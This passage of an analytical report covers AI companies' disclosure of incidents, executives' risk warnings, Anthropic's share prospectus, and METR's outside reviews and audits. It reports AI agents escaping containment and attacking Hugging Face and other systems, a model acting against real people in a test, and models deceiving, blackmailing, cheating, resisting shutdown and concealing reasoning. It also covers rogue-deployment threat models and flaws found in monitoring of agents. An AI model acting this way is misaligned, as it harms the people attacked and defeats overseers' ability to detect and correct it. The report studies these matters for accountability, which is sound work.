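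Readers can correct for some of the penalty if companies publish how thoroughly they searched. In the example, if the careful company knows that its search catches about 80 per cent of incidents, its eight reports imply a total of about ten (8 ÷ 0.8 = 10). The careless company can't make this estimate. A company can measure its catch rate by checking how many known incidents its search finds. Anthropic's wider search found all four of its known cases again. This is mildly reassuring, but four is a small number and the staff who designed the search knew what they were looking for.

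### Making it cheaper to report

Shared alerts would let companies warn one another before they are ready to disclose an incident publicly. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems when a test gave it internet access. The next day, in an AISI test with internet access, the same model began to act against real people. A short private message to everyone testing the model might have prevented this, but neither organisation's announcement mentions one. An alert need only give the model, the conditions and the kind of harm. Sending one would do little damage to a company's reputation, but the public would not benefit if companies sent alerts instead of publishing.

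Deadlines discourage companies from delaying disclosure until a convenient time. They work best when each part of the disclosure has its own. A company can tell victims that their systems are at risk within a day or so, and tell the public what happened within a week or two, as OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all did once they had identified the conduct. Explaining the cause takes longer, and a rule that demanded a full explanation within a week would produce more statements like the one Anthropic had to withdraw. A better rule would require a preliminary account, labeled as such, and a date for the next one.

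Companies can also decide in advance what they will report. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment in September, and Anthropic says it is setting criteria for what it will publish about its models' behaviour and when. Once a company has announced such criteria, publishing an unpleasant finding looks less like an admission of fault, and a company that leaves one out breaks its own rules, although it could still set the criteria narrowly.

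Common rules would do more, because they would also apply to companies that prefer not to disclose. METR has proposed that AI companies log these incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth. Existing public registers cannot replace such logs. For example, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that draws on news reports, so the monitor can include only incidents that are already public. A shared log would reduce the penalty for disclosure only if every developer had to contribute and recorded near misses as well as successful attacks.

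Finally, people who report problems need protection. The staff who let the June run continue made a mistake that is obvious in hindsight. If OpenAI punished them, their colleagues would have a reason to leave the next alarm out of the log. OpenAI described the decision without naming the staff involved, and Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff look for the weakness in the system instead of a person to blame.

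Regulators could treat companies in a similar way and go easier on one that reports promptly and fully than on one that waits for a victim to complain. But a company harmed by the incident should still be able to claim its costs. Hugging Face had to repair its servers and replace its passwords no matter how frank OpenAI was afterwards.

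## Warning the public about danger

The leaders of AI companies warn the public about harm that hasn't happened yet, usually in essays, interviews and petitions. Far more people hear these warnings than read a system card, and the leaders often stand to gain if the public believes their products are powerful.

### What each kind of statement commits the speaker to

Someone who gives a false warning in an essay or interview risks only their reputation, and risks little of that if the warning is vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Even with a number, this warning is too vague for anyone to show that it was wrong, because it has no date or definition of "badly".

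A petition has to be worded so that many people will accept it. A signature therefore shows that someone agrees with the request, but it is weak evidence of how worried they are.

Testimony is more demanding, because lawmakers can ask follow-up questions and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. But there is no penalty for an honest forecast that turns out wrong. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards in case their models could help novices, which suggests that his timing was about right, at least by the labs' own tests. Whether a novice could carry out such an attack is still uncertain.

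A share prospectus carries the most legal risk. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the document misstates a fact that matters to investors or misleads them by omitting one. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, while its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they checked the document with reasonable care. The State of AI, a news site, contrasted this liability with Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk, which it called "unusually cheap" for the company.

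### From the January essay to the September call

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He asked readers to imagine a new country appearing around 2027 with 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear from it. The inhabitants stand for copies of an AI model. They might have hostile aims of their own, or terrorists might use them, or a dictator might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they could put much of the population out of work, and rapid change could destabilise society in unforeseen ways. Amodei thought such AI might be only one to two years away but could also be considerably further off.

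On the first danger, Amodei rejected the view that a model trained to obey cannot turn on anyone, pointing out that models had already shown deception, blackmail and cheating in tests. He also rejected the argument that disaster is almost inevitable because a model trained to pursue many goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them. He said this argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

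His own claim was weaker. He argued that training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that a capable enough model could do enormous harm with it. This argument is more robust because it does not depend on any one explanation for the behaviour. It is also harder to test, since no single observation would count strongly against it.

In January Amodei wanted only limited rules, mainly to make companies disclose more, and said much stronger action would need better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By June he had decided the risks were clearly here. His main example in *Policy on the AI Exponential* was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He now wanted binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that can ground an unsafe aircraft. Outside testers would examine frontier models for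 risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or withdraw a model that failed.

To his credit, Amodei had said in advance what kind of evidence would lead him to ask for more, and he did ask for more when he thought he had it. However, he himself decided that a model built by his own company was that evidence.

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*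 (2026), the signatories turned to the government because no lab thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

The statement had the most support at Anthropic, where 9.8 per cent of employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and Google DeepMind, according to a rough count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

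Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". They had opened by saying that a better future was "not guaranteed". Soares found this a strange description of a dispute in which some experts put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it above 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate and justified, because it let people with very different fears sign the same request. It also means that nobody can tell from the list how many signatories think the danger is extreme.

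One of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. According to The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

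In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published days later on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, acting as what he called a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

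Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which Anthropic promised to do even if others did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from current models if they had an extra year or two.

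### What the replies committed anyone to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

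Altman's reply is the most useful of the three because outsiders can check whether the evaluators arrive. Musk's qualification removes much of what he endorsed. Amodei's worry about AI speeding up its own development concerns work inside the companies, which holding back a release does not slow.

President Trump rejected the idea. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he complained of "very negative forces" who exaggerated the dangers, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold China back. But seventeen days after Amodei's call, Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies' first duties under the accord are to set up internal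 safety teams and hire outside auditors, which is much closer to Amodei's first step than to a limit on speed.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Risks to the business take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors; Meta's filing had 15,600.

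The length of a company's list of risks is poor evidence of danger. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, is second on the same chart with 50,400 words, and few people think its products might end civilisation. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk, but listing an unlikely one has almost no downside, so lawyers tend to list everything. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that extinction appears in the same list as damage to Amodei's reputation.

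In its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. It also warned that models helping to build their successors could pass on faults that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". David Hsu, a professor at Wharton, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

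The law requires Anthropic to describe these dangers to prospective investors, so its IPO filing mostly presents them as threats to its business, such as a safety incident that could bring regulation and bad publicity. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company said little about the risks to everyone else and argued that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

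Anthropic's messages to its three main audiences differ most on whether it should be building AI that improves itself.

| Subject | To the public | To lawmakers | To investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself | Pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | Test for it, and set speed limits to prevent the full version | Anthropic will lose to rivals without it, by Mowshowitz's reading |
| Slowing down | The industry must do it | Companies need government help to coordinate | Anthropic will admit evaluators, but the rest must apply to everyone |
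| Danger to humanity | Serious, but "our odds are good" | May later call for stricter rules than those for aircraft | One of many risks to the business |

These statements can all be true. A company can believe that self-improving AI is dangerous, want everyone to slow down, and still plan to build it if nobody else stops. But someone who heard only one of the statements would poorly understand the company's position. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal company. The November delay to Anthropic's next training run supports his criticism about sacrifices, since an investor who relied on the October filing would have had little reason to expect the company to slow down alone.

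### The charge that warnings are marketing

A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the January essay a "marketing message", though he did not think it insincere. Quartz wrote that it "also reads as a positioning statement". Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator on 1 June, so the September call came while the company was preparing to sell shares.

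Others say the purpose of the warnings is to shape the law. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei may be sincere and that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and asks why the leader should set the pace for everyone. He would take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

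Amodei does not deny that a reputation for safety helps his company, and his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on that benefit. He writes in his November essay that he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but notes that applicants may praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want the job.

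So the warnings are useful to Anthropic, but that does not settle whether they are true. A disease may be spreading even if the pharmaceutical company that warns about it sells more medicine as a result. The motive does make a warning weaker evidence, though. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. If the company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 60 per cent of the time when it was not, the warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 27 per cent (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.27). The reader should look for evidence that the company does not control.

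Some of the year's warnings came from people with less to gain from them. Coxon gave up a job at a company about to list its shares. Of the 1,134 people in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the early signatory list, 267 were anonymous and so gained no publicity from signing. Hubinger's estimate made his employer's prospectus harder to write, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked that the lawyers should list employees' social media posts among the risks. These cases are good evidence that many people inside the labs are sincerely afraid, but weaker evidence that the fears are right, because colleagues who see the same data and socialize together can make the same mistakes.

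Anthropic's June proposal weakens the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge, because its rules would exempt start-ups and cover Anthropic itself. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They could still suit Anthropic better than its large rivals, because it already publishes the risk reports they would require. A slowdown could also preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which will appeal more to the leading company than to those well behind it.

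### Checking the warning about Mythos

Most of these warnings are about the future, but outsiders could check Anthropic's April claims about Mythos Preview within months. Many people suspected that the company was exaggerating the model's hacking ability. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Epoch found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but was unclear on the practical gain in finding them. The distinction matters because a flaw is much more dangerous once somebody has a working attack, and because defenders mostly need help finding and repairing flaws. Anthropic's partners reported a long list of flaws, but this does not show how much Mythos Preview helped find them, because nobody knows how many an older model would have found with the same money and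 attention.

The warning was therefore right about the ability that best justified restricting the model. The model was seven months ahead of trend, so other labs would probably catch up soon, as Anthropic had predicted. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking within five months of the April announcement, so if anything Anthropic overestimated how long catching up would take.

Amodei went further in June, when he wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were tools of strategic consequence. Epoch's review does not support that much certainty. The April announcement was more than marketing because it warned of a real danger, but some of the claims Anthropic later based on it were too confident.

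### When a company cannot say what it found

Epoch could do this work because Anthropic had published enough to examine. But publishing some findings would help attackers. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

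On 5 December the companies responded in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, with proofs that a computer could check. Because the papers were public, an outside panel of cryptographers could establish that the new attack did not break the American standards based on lattices, and advise everyone to keep moving to them. For the withheld findings, the public has to rely on the companies and on officials, who urged a faster switch to newer methods but saw no "immediate and widespread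 threat".

Withholding the method is reasonable if the affected systems are in wide use and will take years to replace, but secrecy has limits. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Even if the method stays secret, a rival's researchers who hear that a weakness exists learn that a search may pay off.

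A company in this position can still give the public useful information. It can offer advice, such as which kinds of system to replace first, without explaining the attack. It can let independent cryptographers examine the findings and publish their view of how serious they are. It can set a date for reviewing whether to release more. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full findings, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. When the company releases the findings, readers can use the code to check that it has not changed them, but not whether they are correct.

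### What makes a warning useful

A warning helps people most when they can tell how likely the harm is, how it would happen and when. The main warnings of 2026 each leave out some of this information.

| Warning | Chance | How the harm would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | None given | Five kinds of danger, described at length | Powerful AI perhaps within one to two years |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | "A real risk" | AI research speeds up beyond human control | None given |
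| Hubinger, September | Above 10 per cent | Superintelligence that nobody knows how to align | "Within the decade" |
| Amodei, 12 September | None given | A swarm of agents takes over the internet | 6 to 12 months |

Hubinger's number usefully shows how seriously someone close to the work takes the danger. But nobody will ever be able to score it against the outcome, because a 10 per cent forecast may still have been right if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to check if it doesn't. Amodei's September warning has no probability but is much easier to test. It covers what a swarm could do between March and September 2027, and evaluators could release agents into a large simulated network and measure how far they spread. If the agents failed badly in September 2027, Amodei would have been wrong about the timing, regardless of his views on the longer term.

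Speakers should also say what would change their minds. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he named no test result or event that would convince him of this. A more useful statement would name one result that would make Anthropic stop and another that would make it drop a particular fear.

Finally, people can compare a warning with what the speaker does. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* reports that Altman called going public now "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety, and said OpenAI would not do so in 2026. This fits his support for pacing, although worries about profits could also explain the delay. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, an investment researcher said concern about AI's path to profitability had grown sharply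 since June.

Anthropic's conduct is mixed. It let evaluators in and delayed a training run, and both steps match what Amodei had asked of the industry. But it also went ahead with its share sale and, by Mowshowitz's count, has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. A draft of the prospectus showed that it could not cancel most of its cloud contracts. Some of that computing power will serve customers or safety research, but a long slowdown would cost a company much more if it had to pay for computing power it wasn't using than if it could cancel.

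## Opening the evidence to outside reviewers and auditors

Public evidence is not enough to fully test a company's warnings or safety claims. The company can help by showing its private evidence to outsiders and letting them report their conclusions. In an external review, an outside body publishes its judgement of the company's safety argument. An audit goes further, because the auditor uses non-public evidence to check whether the company's claims are true and its controls work. METR has published several reviews and has begun work that resembles an audit.

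### How a review runs

METR explains in an appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the company and the reviewer first settle the scope. METR judged only the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It did not consider whether the models could help a novice make a biological weapon, so its review does not show that the models are safe in general.

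On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft and a version showing its planned cuts. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from tests of the models' behavior, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's autonomy threshold. Anthropic and METR discussed the material in a shared Slack channel.

A reviewer who reads only what a company offers will miss anything the company did not think to share. METR therefore sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently hide a dangerous ability, that staff had never seen it underperform on purpose, and that training had not penalized it for writing down bad intentions. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication, it had interviewed only one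 volunteer and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview is limited evidence about a whole company.

The list produced the most valuable result of the review. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can make the reasoning less revealing, and much of Anthropic's argument relied on reading it. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, which Anthropic found only because METR asked a precise question.

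Reviewers have to keep secrets to get this kind of access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This reassures the company, but it also means fewer colleagues can criticise the reviewers' reasoning. Reviewers are also a target for thieves. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

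The company then reads the draft review and may revise its report in response. In one case, METR had raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version, and the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. These exchanges improve the company's argument, but readers of the final report don't see the weaker argument the company first believed. In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and revised texts, which keeps the original's faults on record.

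Anthropic also asked METR to assess how much the company had redacted, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether anything redacted mattered to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The final report included more about this.

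Anthropic checked METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says both sides understood that the check was meant to prevent leaks, and Anthropic made no changes. But this understanding was informal, so the arrangement relied on Anthropic's restraint.

### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

In October 2025 METR accepted the pilot report's conclusion but disagreed about what the models could do without written reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might be able to conceal a bad motive or recognise a test without reasoning in writing, because training could make either a habit. It still considered this unlikely to cause serious harm, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that was bound to weaken as models improved.

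The next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

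METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been on public sale for weeks without a major incident. It was reasonable for a reviewer to use this evidence in March, but Anthropic did not have it when deciding to release the model. METR's agreement therefore does not show that Anthropic's case was strong enough when it released the model.

In May METR went further and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion in its February risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied heavily on the survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people calibrate their answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6 per cent of the total, as a "no".

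METR also objected to the structure of Anthropic's argument, which it said concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked that research might speed up a great deal before then. By November, such a speedup was no longer hypothetical.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. A summary that said only "METR agrees" would have left out METR's objection to the evidence, which matters because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method may use the same method on its next model, when the answer has changed.

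The February report also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had seen some of that evidence through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Timing limits how useful reviews can be. The May review appeared about three months after the report it covered. METR published its reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research 67 and 83 days after Anthropic released the report. At that pace, a thorough review can arrive when the next report is nearly due. A shorter review of the most important claim, published alongside the report, would help readers more than a full review published months later.

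### Agents inside four companies

In these reviews, METR started from an argument that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote the risk assessment itself. The report covers the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally, whether or not they planned to sell them. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored them.

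METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. In separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, METR staff found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems those companies use to monitor their agents.

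None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. However, METR describes three weaknesses in the terms. Before a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without METR disclosing its departure. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR flagged this only when it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions. Finally, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

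The worst of these is that a company could withdraw without readers knowing. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and withdrawn, readers would have seen the same report about the same four companies. The report is also less useful without comparisons between companies, since a customer or a regulator may most want to know which one has the weakest protections.

### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

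METR's most in-depth published review of a single company lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, records of code and of spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research the models had done on their own. It also conducted about 15 interviews on topics that were fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive matters.

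In a few cases Anthropic refused to share relevant information because it was too sensitive. It assigned two employees to the review who, in METR's view, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR could hardly have understood the material in eleven weeks without them, but their help gave Anthropic some influence over what METR examined and how METR interpreted it.

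METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It based the estimate on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

METR's overall estimate had a wider range still: it put the speed-up at around 2 but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A confidence interval reflects scatter in the scores, not the chance that the index measures the wrong thing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's reasons for doubt. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But METR also thought it might be giving too little weight to signs that some growth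 rates had recently risen again.

Outsiders could not have made this measurement. The Indian Express reports that three of the models behind it, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October and were unreleased. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7, and including the newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

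Staff estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls and interviews, people using the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them.

Even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals would not mean the company was moving twelve times as fast. Suppose staff work takes 55 per cent of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 45. If staff work becomes 12 times as fast with AI, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50 of its former time, so it moves only twice as fast. The two figures can therefore both be right, although this example doesn't show that they are.

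METR estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This only partly answers the objection that Anthropic was simply spending more on computing power, because researchers also use a great deal of it for experiments.

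METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. This is its most alarming finding, but also one of its least certain. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received new information, and it said it was not confident in its current view.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR published two reports that day. The other reviewed the August risk report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. In August, the company claimed that progress had not yet doubled. Some of the gap between that claim and the November figure may be real growth, since the August report described the company in mid-July and two of the three new models came later. But METR's criticism does not depend on those later models alone,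 because the private figures behind the August report were already close to two.

### Trusting a judgement without the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. It could not remove METR's overall conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

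In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, argued in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the decision a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it. He also stressed that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions.

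The argument is coherent, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down should take it seriously. Its weakness is that the more a company's methods speed up its research, the more dangerous they are to describe, so on this reasoning the public would see the least evidence about the most serious acceleration.

METR's verdict is still useful to readers because Anthropic could not rewrite it and METR doesn't share in Anthropic's profits. The verdict also went against what at least some of the people involved had expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Hugging Face investigation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When people change their minds after seeing private evidence, that is some reason to think the evidence is strong.

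When experts who have read the evidence disagree about it, a reader who has not read it cannot tell which of them they would agree with, and should use METR's range of 1.3 to 3 rather than a single exact number. The finding embarrassed Anthropic, which had just called for a slowdown. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and news that a company's products are improving twice as fast attracts investors. The work had begun earlier in the year, so the timing was probably not deliberate.

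A company can withhold parts of a report from the public and still give the full version to a second reviewer who has no stake in the first reviewer's reputation. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the full report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's idea of a subpoena. A government institute with secure facilities could read the withheld passages and say publicly whether it agreed with METR.

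Companies can also publish a less detailed version of material they would otherwise cut. Before releasing its August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes. It disclosed its own conflict of interest and called the section largely faithful. It also wrote, in an objection Anthropic published, that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment when it could have described the incident in general terms.

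An AI reviewer can read far more than a person can in the same time. But this one was judging an argument about whether models like itself were trustworthy, so its specific criticisms, which people can check, are more useful than its general approval.

### Four levels of assurance

When people read that an outsider has "audited" a company, they need to know whether the outsider spent three weeks using a chat interface or three years with free access inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear.

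| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, some private documents, a few interviews | Largely takes the company's word, so it would miss any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, interviews across the company, models without safeguards | Catches sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or hidden training runs |
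| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Catches most concealment, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several separate audit teams, checks on the hardware, short-notice inspections | Designed to catch a determined cheat, including small hidden training runs |

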